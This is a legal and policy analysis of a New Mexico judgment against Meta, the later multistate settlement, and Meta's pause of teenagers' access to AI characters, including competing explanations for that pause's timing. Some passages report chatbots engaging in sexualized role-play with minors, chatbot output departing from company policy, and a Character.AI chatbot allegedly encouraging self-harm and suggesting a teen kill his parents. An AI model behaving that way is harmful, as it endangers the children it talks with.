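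Biedscheid then had to decide whether Meta had caused the harm. Zachary Ward, the state's expert in health statistics, analyzed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students. He estimated that 21 percent of those aged 11 to 17 who had a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. That came to one in ten of all children that age. Experts for Meta replied that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid considered their approach too restrictive and found Ward's conclusions reasonable.

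Ward's numbers deserve more caution than they received. He adjusted for other influences that the survey recorded, but a survey taken at one time cannot easily show whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turned to social media. The psychologist Jean Twenge partly filled this gap with testimony about studies that follow people over time and experiments in which people give up social media.

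The estimates also cover social media as a whole. A 2024 Pew Research study in evidence found that 73 percent of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 57 percent used TikTok, against 50 percent for Instagram and 20 percent for Facebook. The state's own representative agreed that criminals mainly use Snapchat for sextortion. Biedscheid found it enough that Meta was a substantial cause, even if other companies were too. He followed the California lead paint case, in which the court held each manufacturer liable for a nuisance that several had created.

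The statute also requires that a defendant act knowingly. Meta's internal May 2020 presentation "Teen Fundamentals" described the teenage brain as about 80 percent mature and teenagers as "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward. Biedscheid treated it as evidence that Meta knew whom its engagement features would affect. He also cited the 75,000 violations the jury found as evidence that Meta's conduct was unreasonable.

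### The finding about chatbots

Biedscheid found that Meta's recommendations connected predators with children. He added that the harmful engagement extended to people using Meta's chatbots "in a sexualized way", relying on the 7 May testimony of Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation. Levine explained how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots to create sexualized interactions, and why this is dangerous for users under 18.

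Biedscheid summarized this testimony in one sentence, citing about eight pages of a trial transcript of more than 21,600 pages. He did not mention how often such conversations happened, whether any New Mexico child had taken part in one, or which of Meta's chatbots Levine had discussed. The finding therefore establishes that people can misuse the chatbots, but gives little indication of how much harm has resulted. He also did not mention chatbots in his analysis of what caused the state's youth mental health crisis, so his conclusion that Meta created a public nuisance would almost certainly hold without this finding.

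He returned to the subject when he explained his orders. Meta had spent considerable time in both phases showing that teenagers work hard to get around its age checks and other safety tools. Yet he wrote that the company "expressed exasperated surprise" that people were not using its chatbots as intended. He concluded that malicious or mischievous use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

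This is his strongest reasoning about chatbots. Meta had defended its age checks by citing teenagers' ingenuity, so it could hardly claim to be unaware of that ingenuity when designing a newer product.

### What Meta must do about chatbots

The order requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" New Mexico users under 18 from "engaging in romantic or sexualized interactions" with its AI chatbots. Meta must also prohibit and prevent adults in the state from using a chatbot "in a manner that simulates or discusses a sexualized or romantic interaction" with anyone under 18.

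The order applies to chatbots in general, so it covers both the AI characters and the Meta AI assistant. It probably also covers characters designed by users, since they run on Meta's software. But Biedscheid limited his abatement orders to Facebook and Instagram and expressly excluded WhatsApp, so the order may not cover the same chatbot on WhatsApp.

The judge did not mention the January pause. He credited Meta with "significant improvements to adolescent protections" during the lawsuit and barred it from weakening the minimum protections without permission from the state or the court. Since the pause is not among the protections he listed, Meta could probably let New Mexico teenagers use AI characters again without breaking the order, as long as it prevented romantic and sexualized conversations.

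| | January pause | August order |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide | New Mexico |
| Apps | All Meta apps | Facebook and Instagram |
| Chatbots | AI characters only | AI characters and the Meta AI assistant |
| Teenagers | No conversations with characters on any subject | No romantic or sexualized interactions |
| Adults | No change | No sexualized or romantic role-play or discussion involving minors |
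| Duration | Until Meta's new version is ready | Five years |

The restriction on adults resembles what Meta's safety staff wanted in early 2024. The restriction on teenagers goes further than Zuckerberg's reported position at the time, because it also covers older teenagers and non-explicit romance.

The order will be difficult to apply. To "prevent" something, a company must ensure that it doesn't happen, which takes more than writing a rule against it, and Biedscheid allowed no margin for error. The internal tests that Damon McCoy cited show how far a chatbot's behavior can depart from the company's own policies.

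The word "discusses" is a bigger problem because, read literally, it could stop a mother from asking the assistant what to do about a man who has sent her daughter sexual messages, or an adult from talking about being abused as a child. Biedscheid surely did not intend this, but he wrote no exception for people seeking help. He also did not consider whether the First Amendment limits what a court can stop adults from discussing with a chatbot.

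The protection for teenagers depends on Meta recognizing that they are minors. When Meta believes someone is under 18 but cannot estimate an exact age, Biedscheid requires it to treat that person as a minor until they prove otherwise. A 16-year-old whose account looks like an adult's would still go unprotected, as under the pause.

### The $567 million fund

Meta must pay the money into an abatement fund, in addition to the jury's $375 million penalty. Nearly three-quarters is for treatment.

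| Purpose | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million | Media campaigns, lessons in schools, training for adults who work with children |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million | Identifying young people who need care |
| Referral, linkage and coordination | $15 million | Connecting them with services |
| Treatment | $420 million | Clinical and behavioral health programs and their staff |
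| Implementation and evaluation | $9 million | Setting up the programs and overseeing spending |

Dana Weiner, the child welfare expert who designed the state's plan, had proposed 15 years of spending and new community health centers. Biedscheid allowed five years of spending and no new buildings. He reasoned that a 15-year plan would inevitably treat harms that do not yet exist, which is beyond the scope of abatement.

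He also reduced the amount because other social media companies share the blame. He referred to Meta's market share but did not state it or explain how he had measured it, so readers cannot reconstruct the final figure.

Biedscheid found no earlier New Mexico case in which a court had created such a fund. He relied on the lead paint case and on a 2025 federal appeals court decision that West Virginia law allows such a fund for the opioid crisis. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compared the fund to paying for an environmental cleanup.

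The comparison matters because New Mexico's nuisance statute provides for abatement, not damages. Lessons about online safety fit easily within abatement, but paying to treat a teenager who is already depressed looks more like compensation for an injury. Even so, under Meta's own analogy a court could make the factory cure existing harm. Biedscheid left the rules for running the fund to later orders.

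### Changes to Facebook and Instagram

Many of the product orders came from Meta's own proposals, which makes it harder for the company to call them infeasible. The main ones are:

- **Time.** Users under 18 may spend no more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined.
- **Notifications.** Meta must turn off push notifications for minors from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, though it may exempt messages from people they are connected to and urgent alerts.
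- **Like counts.** Meta must hide these from minors unless a parent agrees to show them.
- **Contact with adults.** Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who is not connected to it, or let such an adult message the minor.
- **Age.** Meta must try to develop software within two years that identifies children under 13, and must ask suspected under-13s for proof of age.
- **Warnings.** Minors must see a banner linking to safety information at least once a week, and adults at least once a month.
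- **Abuse reports.** A person must review each report of new child sexual abuse material involving New Mexico users before Meta sends it on.

The time limit averages three hours a day over a 30-day month, so it would affect only heavy users. According to testimony in May, the top 1 percent of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spent 290 minutes or more a day on it. At 290 minutes a day, a teenager would reach the limit after about 18 days.

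In place of the 99 percent detection target, Biedscheid told Meta to improve its detection rate for new abuse material by at least 5 percent over the five years. This target is far more modest, but measuring progress still requires Meta to estimate how much material it misses. He also did not specify whether the 5 percent is relative or in percentage points, so it is unclear whether a rate of 60 percent, for example, must rise to 63 or to 65.

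The orders last five years and apply only to users in New Mexico. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told the Associated Press that Meta could identify those users fairly well from their internet addresses. Huamani and Schuettler reported that Meta had no deadline to introduce the measures. Most have none, but Biedscheid did set some dates, including 30 days for Meta to report its current detection rate. Meta must also file a public progress report every six months.

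### What Biedscheid refused

Biedscheid agreed with the state that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations contribute to addictive use among teenagers, but he left all three in place for several distinct reasons.

One of the judge's concerns was Section 230. These features determine how people see other users' posts, so he thought ordering Meta to change them would come too close to regulating third-party content. He considered notifications and like counts safer to restrict. A notification can arrive when nobody is using the app, and Meta can hide a like count without altering the post.

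He also thought that dictating how Meta displays content would raise First Amendment problems, and that dictating the algorithms would probably violate the amendment. He did not develop this argument separately or cite a First Amendment decision to support it.

Biedscheid also made an argument about competition that does not depend on speech. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat use similar features but were not defendants. If only Meta had to remove them, it could lose users to its rivals while teenagers kept scrolling elsewhere. He thought legislatures and regulators should set such rules for the whole industry.

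The competition argument is reasonable, but he applied it unevenly. The 90-hour limit also applies only to Meta, and a teenager who reaches it can open TikTok. The two measures may differ in degree, since the limit affects only heavy users, while removing infinite scroll would change the app for every teenager.

The judge's use of Section 230 is harder to defend. He relied partly on *Anderson v. TikTok* when he held that the law did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim. *Anderson* is a 2024 federal appeals decision about a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. That court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity, which Section 230 does not cover. If the same is true of Meta's recommendations, Section 230 is a weak reason for leaving them alone, and the First Amendment becomes a stronger one because it protects expressive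 activity.

Biedscheid also called the state's proposals for the algorithms "vague and aspirational", and compared them to putting a factory in receivership, where a court-appointed outsider runs the business. He rejected the safety monitor for similar reasons, since the state wanted the monitor to decide both what to measure and how much was too much. He left open appointing one later if the two sides kept returning to court over the same requirement.

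Biedscheid did not order stricter age checks, mainly because of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 federal law that restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13. He concluded that he could not order Meta to collect such data even to find out who was under 13. He instead adopted measures that Meta had proposed, which he called "far from ideal or sufficient".

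The judge also declined to ban end-to-end encryption on Facebook, which few New Mexico teenagers use. Instagram had already stopped offering it, and he ordered Meta not to bring it back. He left WhatsApp out because it does not recommend people or content to teenagers, and decided the privacy its encryption provides outweighs the risk.

### Reactions and the appeal

KANW (2026) reported that Torrez called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limited his office's ability to protect children online. Section 230 and COPPA both fit that description.

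Some researchers wanted the ruling to go further. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that she was disappointed Biedscheid had not restricted autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations, though she welcomed the hidden like counts and the barriers between children and unknown adults. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics said it was unclear which features do the most harm, and that their combination is what matters. If she is right, removing notifications while leaving infinite scroll may achieve less than one would expect from the testimony about each feature.

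Others questioned whether a state court should set such rules. Neama Rahmani, a former federal prosecutor, said the rules needed to be uniform and to come from Congress.

Investors seemed unconcerned. Ortutay and Yu (2026) report in *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* that Meta's shares fell by half a percent.

Meta said it would appeal. Under Rule 12-201 of the New Mexico Rules of Appellate Procedure, a party generally has 30 days from the judgment to file a notice of appeal, which put the deadline in early September 2026. The case would go to the state Court of Appeals. It is unclear whether Meta has filed the notice or whether any court has put the order on hold.

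An appeal could delay the changes considerably. If Meta posts a bond guaranteeing that it can pay, the five-year period is paused until the appeal ends. Biedscheid did not say explicitly whether Meta would have to follow the chatbot restrictions and the other measures in the meantime.

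## Teen access to Meta's AI since the pause

As of 6 December 2026, Meta had not announced that teenagers could use AI characters again or given a date for the new version that would end the pause. In the meantime, it added ways for parents to follow what teenagers discuss with the Meta AI assistant. In August, it accepted court-enforced limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram across most of the United States.

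### The status of the AI characters

The evidence that the pause continues is mostly indirect. The American Bazaar (2026) reported in late April that the pause had changed Meta's plan to let parents block particular characters or turn them off. Meta said in January that its promised parental controls would apply to the latest version of the characters. The controls it announced in July and October were for the assistant, which suggests that Meta had not yet released new characters for teenagers.

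Companies often test products on small groups without announcing it, so Meta could be running a limited trial somewhere. Some teenagers who gave an adult birthday can probably still reach the AI characters, although Meta's worldwide expansion of age estimation in November should have reduced their number.

The pause has outlasted the jury trial in Santa Fe, which ended on 24 March, and the judge-only trial, which ended on 22 May. If Meta had wanted the characters out of sight only while the Santa Fe jury was sitting, it could have brought them back in the spring. But doing so would still have been risky, because Meta faced another trial over harm to children in August. A delayed redesign would also have kept the characters closed.

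Meta still makes AI products for young people. In late October it released Waddle World, an app that offers children a "Tamagotchi-style pet raising" experience (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids*). A Tamagotchi is a toy with a digital pet that its owner has to feed and look after. It is unclear whether Waddle World's pets can hold a conversation. If they can, they would be hard to distinguish from AI characters, and the app's users may be younger than the teenagers who lost access to those characters in January.

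### Parental controls on the assistant

In April 2026 Meta began showing parents the topics their teenagers raised with its AI in its social apps. The American Bazaar listed the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil as the first countries, with a worldwide release due within weeks. The feature was part of what Meta had previewed in October 2025.

On 16 July Meta began alerting parents when a teenager's conversation with its AI assistant suggests that the teenager may be at risk of suicide or self-harm. The assistant already directed teenagers who seemed to be considering suicide or self-harm to crisis helplines and encouraged them to talk to a parent or another trusted adult. For the alerts, Meta uses warning signs it developed with experts, and each alert links to advice and support, as Hutchinson reported in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (2026).

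Meta said it would err on the side of caution at first, so some parents will get alerts about teenagers who are in no danger. That is probably better than missing a suicidal child. But after one false alarm, a teenager may stop confiding in the assistant or move to a chatbot their parents cannot see. Meta said it was refining the alerts to avoid distressing parents unnecessarily.

A bigger limitation is that the alerts reach only parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. At launch, the alerts worked in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Teenagers whose parents have never set up supervision still get the helpline numbers, but their parents don't get an alert about the conversation.

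On 5 October Meta extended parental supervision to its separate Meta AI app. CoRRiENTE's *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026) confirmed that the release was worldwide, including Japan. Parents who turn supervision on can see the topics their teenager has asked about over the past seven days, but not the conversations themselves. According to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026), they can also switch the teenager from the default 13+ setting to "Limited Content", which narrows the kinds of conversation the assistant will have.

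Showing parents only topics, rather than full transcripts, could protect some teenagers who ask a chatbot about sexuality or a violent parent because they can't ask at home. But parents would see the same topic, such as relationships, whether the assistant had given sensible advice about a breakup or started role-playing as a new boyfriend.

The 2025 investigations were about problems with what the chatbot said. The July alerts are about self-harm, so they don't address those problems. A parent can choose the stricter setting, but otherwise has to trust Meta's default protections.

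The child advocacy group Fairplay criticized Meta's August agreement with the states as "too focused on offering parents tools rather than restricting harmful features". The criticism applies at least as well to the AI controls, since most of them do nothing until a parent turns on supervision. The pause is much stronger because it applies to every teenager Meta can identify, whatever their parents do.

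### The agreement of 26 August

The agreement ended a federal trial in Oakland, California. A coalition of states had sued Meta there in October 2023, six weeks before New Mexico filed its own case. The states accused the company of building features that drive compulsive use by children, misleading families about the risks, and collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent.

The trial opened on 18 August before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. It was a bellwether, a trial of a few plaintiffs' claims that helps both sides judge what the other claims are worth. The four states were California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026). Earlier that month, a federal appeals court had refused to let Meta use Section 230 to stop the trial.

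Lawyers expected the trial to last seven weeks, but the sides settled in the second week. Mosseri began testifying late on Tuesday 25 August, according to PBS. Meta signed the agreement that day, and the parties announced it on Wednesday.

The California Attorney General described the settlement as proposed and still needing court approval. The marketing news site PPC Land reported that the court entered the judgment on the day of the announcement, so its deadlines run from 27 August.

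The main agreement is with 51 attorneys general, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Meta will pay them up to $17.1 billion. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported that Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, which brings the total to about $18 billion. New Mexico and Florida did not join.

Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, block them between midnight and 6 a.m., and mute their notifications during the school day. It must also hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup, and strengthen its age checks. An independent auditor will check its compliance for five years. Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, called the two-hour limit a default. Meta (2026) said teenagers could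 not turn off the daily limits, so if anyone can change them, it is presumably parents.

Some of the terms depend on Meta's competitors. The two-hour limit binds Meta for up to five years. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar rules, the limit falls to one hour and lasts ten years, according to *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026). About 30 percent of the money, or more than $5 billion, also depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching rules, as the privacy group EPIC pointed out.

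On the day it settled, Meta publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the rules. If they agree, Meta will have to pay more and accept a stricter limit, but it will no longer risk losing teenagers to apps that have no limit. Biedscheid had the same worry about competition when he did not restrict infinite scroll and autoplay.

Critics found fault with the agreement for different reasons:

- Fairplay was disappointed that Meta does not have to turn off, by default, the recommendation algorithms that connect children with predators.
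- Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the new choices for families but warned that age checks would intrude on every user's privacy.
- Julie Scelfo, who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, thought the payment was far too small. It is roughly 1 percent of Meta's market value.

Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer at Blank Rome, was more forgiving. He told Gioino that the terms were steps in the right direction and that a settlement should not have to be perfect.

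### Chatbots and the agreement

Torrez told Gioino that he had hoped for a national settlement as strong as New Mexico's order, including "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors". He also wanted stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages. He still called the settlement real progress.

The terms that Gioino and Wilkins listed do not mention chatbots or AI characters. The agreement could still contain a minor clause on AI, but Torrez had good reason to read it closely, and his comments make it very unlikely that it restricts romantic conversations the way Biedscheid's order does.

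The history of the two cases helps explain the difference. The other states' case was about compulsive use of Facebook and Instagram, so their attorneys general would have had to bargain for a restriction on chatbots, which were not central to it. New Mexico's case did not focus on chatbots at first either, but the state later added evidence about them.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said the settlement went "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order". He was right about screen time. The settlement allows two hours a day, or 60 hours in a 30-day month, while Biedscheid allowed 90. The settlement also keeps teenagers off the apps at night, whereas Biedscheid only silenced their notifications. But New Mexico obtained a chatbot protection that the other states apparently did not.

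It is unclear whether Meta offered New Mexico a place in the agreement. The state had little financial reason to give up its own judgments to join. Its two awards against Meta total $942 million, while an equal split of $17.1 billion among 51 governments would give each about $335 million. New Mexico would probably have received less than that because its population is small. However, the other states' money is more secure because Meta has said it will appeal in New Mexico.

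### Who can change the limits

Three sets of limits now affect how American teenagers use Meta's AI, and they differ most in who has the power to loosen them.

| | Meta's own measures | August agreement | New Mexico order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change them | Meta alone | The federal court, normally at the request of one or both sides | Biedscheid or a higher court; for some minimum protections, the state can also consent |
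| Where they apply | Worldwide for the pause and the Meta AI app controls | 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | New Mexico |
| Products | AI characters in all Meta apps; the Meta AI assistant | Facebook and Instagram | Facebook and Instagram, including chatbots in them |
| How long they last | As long as Meta chooses | Up to five years for the time limit, or ten if competitors join | Five years, unless Meta wins its appeal |
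| Effect on teen AI use | No AI characters; default protections and optional supervision for the assistant | No known restriction on what chatbots may say | No romantic or sexualized interactions with chatbots |

The pause keeps teenagers away from AI characters altogether, but it is also the easiest of Meta's measures to reverse. Meta announced it by adding a few paragraphs to a blog post and could end it the same way. Meta could also drop the self-harm alerts or show parents less information, but it would have to explain those changes to the public, and regulators would certainly notice.

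The agreement is much harder to change. Meta consented to it, so an appeal is unlikely, and a federal judge can enforce it. The agreement may also reduce the time teenagers spend with chatbots, if Meta counts conversations inside Instagram toward the two-hour limit. This effect would be incidental, and a teenager who reached the limit could presumably continue in the Meta AI app.

A 15-year-old who has given Meta their real age cannot use AI characters today, whether they live in Denver or Albuquerque. If Meta brought the characters back next year with looser rules on romance, the August agreement would probably not help the teenager in Denver, though other laws might. In Albuquerque, Meta would have to prevent romantic conversations on Facebook and Instagram or risk violating a court order.

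Even the New Mexico order probably does not cover the assistant in its standalone app. In that app, both teenagers depend on Meta's default protections and on whether their parents have turned on supervision. The October controls therefore matter most there, because neither court order seems to apply.

Legislation could also cover that app. *New Mexico’s attorney general reportedly pushes new social media safety laws* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in August Torrez was working with New Mexico lawmakers on two bills. The bills would extend child safety rules to AI chatbots and remove the cap on penalties under the UPA. Torrez was also preparing to sue an AI company, which he did not name, over a chatbot that he said children had become emotionally attached to.

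## How observers explained the timing of the pause

Meta did not mention any lawsuit in its update of 23 January. In their coverage of the pause, TechCrunch and Fortune mentioned the New Mexico trial, and the Associated Press mentioned the one in Los Angeles. Very few writers said outright that either trial had caused the pause.

### What reporters wrote and what they implied

Most news stories connected the two events by noting that the pause "comes" just before a trial. That is true whatever Meta's reason for the pause. Readers will probably take it as a hint about motive, but the reporter has not claimed one and does not have to provide evidence.

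The Associated Press story mentioned the Los Angeles trial and noted that the chatbot company Character.AI had shut out minors. Oreskovic's article in Fortune mentioned the New Mexico trial and added that OpenAI had just announced age checks for ChatGPT. MediaPost's *Meta Pauses Teen Use Of AI Companions* opened with the New Mexico trial. Engadget described several pressures, including investigations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Texas attorney general, and, unusually, pointed out that Meta was trying to keep chatbots out of the New Mexico trial.

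YPulse, a youth research company, went further in a short item titled *Meta is suspending teen's access to AI characters* (2026), writing that "the timing isn't coincidental for Meta either" and citing a New Mexico trial "over social media addiction". That description fits the Los Angeles case better, since New Mexico's lawsuit focused on sexual exploitation. YPulse was summarizing TechCrunch's report and gave no evidence for its claim about the timing apart from the date.

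*Meta hits pause on its AI characters for teens* (2026), an article on the news site Mashable, mentioned neither trial. It instead called the announcement a "Friday news dump", meaning embarrassing news that a company releases when few journalists will cover it, and said the pause was "clearly an admission" that something could go very wrong with the characters.

Meta announced the pause on a Friday by adding a few paragraphs to an October blog post, and it also spoke to TechCrunch. Speaking to TechCrunch suggests that Meta wasn't trying to keep the pause quiet, but updating an old post also seems an unlikely way to impress future jurors.

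### Who commented on the timing

Josh Golin, executive director of the child advocacy group Fairplay, appears to be the only named advocate who publicly offered a reason at the time. In Fairplay's *Statement on Instagram 'Friend' Counts and Meta Pausing AI Characters for Teens* (2026), issued on 26 January, he said Meta was "clearly feeling the pressure from parents" and was trying to "hold off real accountability with half-measures and good PR". He wanted Meta to make the pause permanent.

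Golin did not mention either trial. "Accountability" could include a jury verdict, but he also asked Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, so he was probably thinking of legislation too. He had made a similar point three months earlier in Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI's Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025), saying that companies like Instagram announce protections for teenagers when they face government pressure and bad publicity. His explanation of the pause therefore rests on how he thinks these companies usually behave, and he did not claim to know how Meta made this decision.

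Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel said the pause would let the company avoid building parental controls twice, and did not discuss the trials. Torrez and the lawyers in the two cases do not seem to have said publicly why Meta acted when it did. Wired quoted the Stanford professor Mark Lemley two days before the pause, but he was talking about Meta's request to exclude chatbots from the trial.

### Five explanations

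These comments, and the documents that came out afterwards, suggest five explanations. Each would lead one to expect something different.

| Explanation | What one would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| The New Mexico trial | Meta acts before jurors are chosen, changes something the state could use against it, and mentions the change in its defense |
| The Los Angeles trial | Meta acts before jury selection there, and chatbots matter to that case |
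| The chatbot documents | Meta acts after it knows what the documents contain but before the public does, then cites the pause in its reply |
| Wider pressure | Meta takes several steps over many months, and other companies take similar ones |
| A redesign | The date follows Meta's product schedule, and a new version for teenagers comes later |

### The New Mexico trial

Meta announced the pause ten days before jury selection in Santa Fe and 17 days before opening statements, which is late for a company preparing for trial. Meta told the court on 10 October that the trial was four months away, so it had known the approximate date for at least 15 weeks. If Meta had wanted to tell jurors that teenagers could no longer use AI characters, it could have closed access in the fall. Instead it announced a block that would start in "the coming weeks", possibly after the trial had begun.

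Biedscheid's refusal on 12 January to end the case without a trial could have prompted a late decision. Meta also needed to prepare in case he let jurors hear about chatbots, and a product it was already withdrawing from teenagers would be easier to defend.

But Meta was arguing at the same time that chatbots had nothing to do with the case. Its worldwide announcement about them came two days after Wired reported that argument and drew attention to the subject its lawyers wanted to avoid. There is also no record that Meta told jurors about the pause, though this counts only slightly against the explanation because lawyers often prepare arguments they never use.

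The pause's worldwide scope does little to show whether Meta acted because of the case. A block limited to New Mexico would have been enough for the Santa Fe court, but it would have looked like a response to the case.

### The Los Angeles trial

The Los Angeles trial was closer to the announcement. Jury selection began days later, in the week of 26 January, according to The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026).

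The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M., was 17 when she sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in 2023. She alleged that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay made her use their apps compulsively, causing anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia. TikTok and Snap settled, which left Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, as defendants. Her case was the first of three test cases from a group of about 1,600 plaintiffs, so Meta had much more at stake than her own damages. On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owed $4.2 million.

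K.G.M.'s case did not involve chatbots, and Axios did not expect lawyers to ask Zuckerberg about them. Withdrawing the AI characters would therefore not have weakened her evidence.

The pause might still have influenced jurors' opinions of Meta before they heard any evidence. If Meta's lawyers shared Laura Marquez-Garrett's view that public awareness of AI would affect jurors, they had a reason to want good news about chatbots before jury selection. But the announcement could just as easily have reminded potential jurors of a problem that would not come up in court.

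The New Mexico case is a more plausible explanation for the timing of the pause than the Los Angeles case, because New Mexico's lawyers had obtained Meta's chatbot records and wanted to use them. The Los Angeles case would be the better explanation based on dates alone.

### The chatbot documents

Outsiders could not have proposed this explanation on 23 January, because the internal messages about romantic chatbots did not become public until three days later. But Meta already had the messages, and on 7 November it had lost a dispute over handing over chatbot records.

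The order of events fits this explanation well. When the messages came out, a Meta representative cited the pause in reply. Reuters ended its story about the messages by saying that Meta had announced the previous week that it had removed teenagers' access entirely. This was slightly wrong, since Meta had said only that it would, but people who read about the 2024 warnings also read that the company had acted.

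Almost any company would mention a recent safety measure in that situation, whatever had led to it. The explanation also works only if Meta expected the messages to come out soon. It might have, because it had asked Biedscheid to exclude chatbots, and the state would probably answer with its best evidence. But there is no sign that Meta knew the date in advance.

Without knowing the date, Meta could have assumed that the messages would come out during a public trial and wanted to act before it began. This version is more plausible, but it is hard to separate from the New Mexico explanation, since the messages risked becoming public because of that trial.

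### Wider pressure and Character.AI's ban

Officials had been asking about companion chatbots for months. The FTC demanded information from seven companies about how their chatbots affect children and teenagers, and the Texas attorney general investigated Meta and others. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general wrote to AI industry leaders about child safety.

On 16 September 2025, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media, told the Senate that seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots, while only 37 percent of their parents knew (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). These figures make it believable that parents were asking Meta for more oversight, as Meta said. By mid-November, California had a law requiring chatbot operators to have procedures for conversations about suicide, and U.S. senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions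 for minors.

The closest precedent came from Character.AI, whose app lets people create chatbot characters and talk to them, much as they do with Meta's AI characters. According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), the company said on 29 October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with customizable chatbots by 25 November, and would build a separate experience for them.

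Character.AI was facing lawsuits at the time, including one over a teenager's suicide. In another, according to Fortune (2025), two Texas families alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a young user to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits by bereaved parents in January 2026, the same month as Meta's announcement.

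Meta and Character.AI both closed character chats to minors and promised them an alternative. Character.AI set a deadline less than four weeks away, while Meta gave no exact date for the block or the alternative. Meta also had less to lose, because characters are just one of many features in its apps but are Character.AI's main product.

Meta had withdrawn or restricted its chatbots before. According to the Mashable article, it removed chatbots based on celebrities in 2024 and took down its own AI character profiles in January 2025 after a backlash. In August 2025, soon after Reuters revealed Meta's chatbot guidelines, the company announced "temporary" limits for teenagers. One of these, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, stopped minors from using custom chatbots that other people had designed for sexual role-play. Bad publicity is enough to explain the August limits, and the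 pause could be a further step in the same direction.

Wider pressure over companion chatbots explains Meta's choice of what to withdraw better than the Los Angeles trial does. Regulators, parents and reporters were worried about these chatbots, and Meta closed its own to teens everywhere. But this explanation doesn't account for the January date, because it would fit almost any date after August 2025, and November would have been a more natural time to follow Character.AI.

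### Meta's redesign

Only Meta's own explanation involves a product deadline. The parental controls it had promised for "early next year" were due by late January, so the company had to tell parents something around then, whether or not it was about to go on trial.

Vogel told The Verge that Meta started developing the new characters after it announced the controls. If so, Meta decided on the redesign between 17 October and 23 January. During those 14 weeks, Character.AI announced its ban, a judge ordered Meta to produce chatbot records, and Torrez publicly accused Meta of misleading parents. Any of these could have influenced the redesign. Vogel may have accurately described what Meta was building but not all of its reasons for building it.

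Meta had not released a new version for teenagers by early December 2026, but this is only weak evidence against its explanation, because software projects often run late. The redesign did not require Meta to close the old characters to teenagers first, which is a bigger problem for the explanation.

### What Meta could gain in court

If a company changes a product just before a trial, the other side may present the change as an admission of fault. New Mexico's rules of evidence greatly reduce that risk.

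Under the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Rule 11-407*, if a defendant takes measures that would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely, the other side may not use those measures to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

Arizona has a similar rule, and vLex's *Rule 407 Subsequent Remedial Measures* explains why. A later fix is not necessarily an admission of fault, since a shopkeeper who installs a handrail after a customer falls may just be careful. Courts also do not want to discourage people from making things safer by using repairs as evidence against them.

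Under this rule, New Mexico could not have argued to jurors that Meta's withdrawal of the characters proved it knew they were dangerous. The state could have used the pause for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if Meta disputed the point, showing that a precaution was feasible.

New Mexico's courts have kept the first exception narrow. In *Yardman v. San Juan Downs* (1995), a jockey sued a racetrack after his horse veered and he fell against a post and rail. A witness for the track testified that he had not thought the place was dangerous. The appeals court held that this testimony did not allow the jockey to use the track's later safety changes as evidence. A Meta witness could probably have defended the AI characters in general terms without allowing the state to use the pause as evidence. It would have been riskier to testify that Meta had no practical way to keep teenagers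 away from the characters.

Another case, *Williams v. BNSF Railway* (2015), is less favorable to Meta. A locomotive engineer was injured while setting a handbrake. The railway had developed and used a trailer to teach handbrake safety before the accident, so the court did not treat the trailer as a later measure. It added that a defendant who knew about a problem and had proposed a remedy before the accident does not get the same protection as one who learns of the danger from the accident.

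New Mexico could have applied that reasoning to parental controls, which Meta's staff had argued for in March 2024. Applying it to the pause would have been harder, because the messages quoted in news reports do not show anyone proposing to withdraw the characters from every teenager. The state also had little need for the argument, since Rule 11-407 does not restrict use of the 2024 messages themselves.

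The rule made it safer for Meta to act before the trial. But Meta would have had the same protection in November, so the rule cannot explain why Meta chose January.

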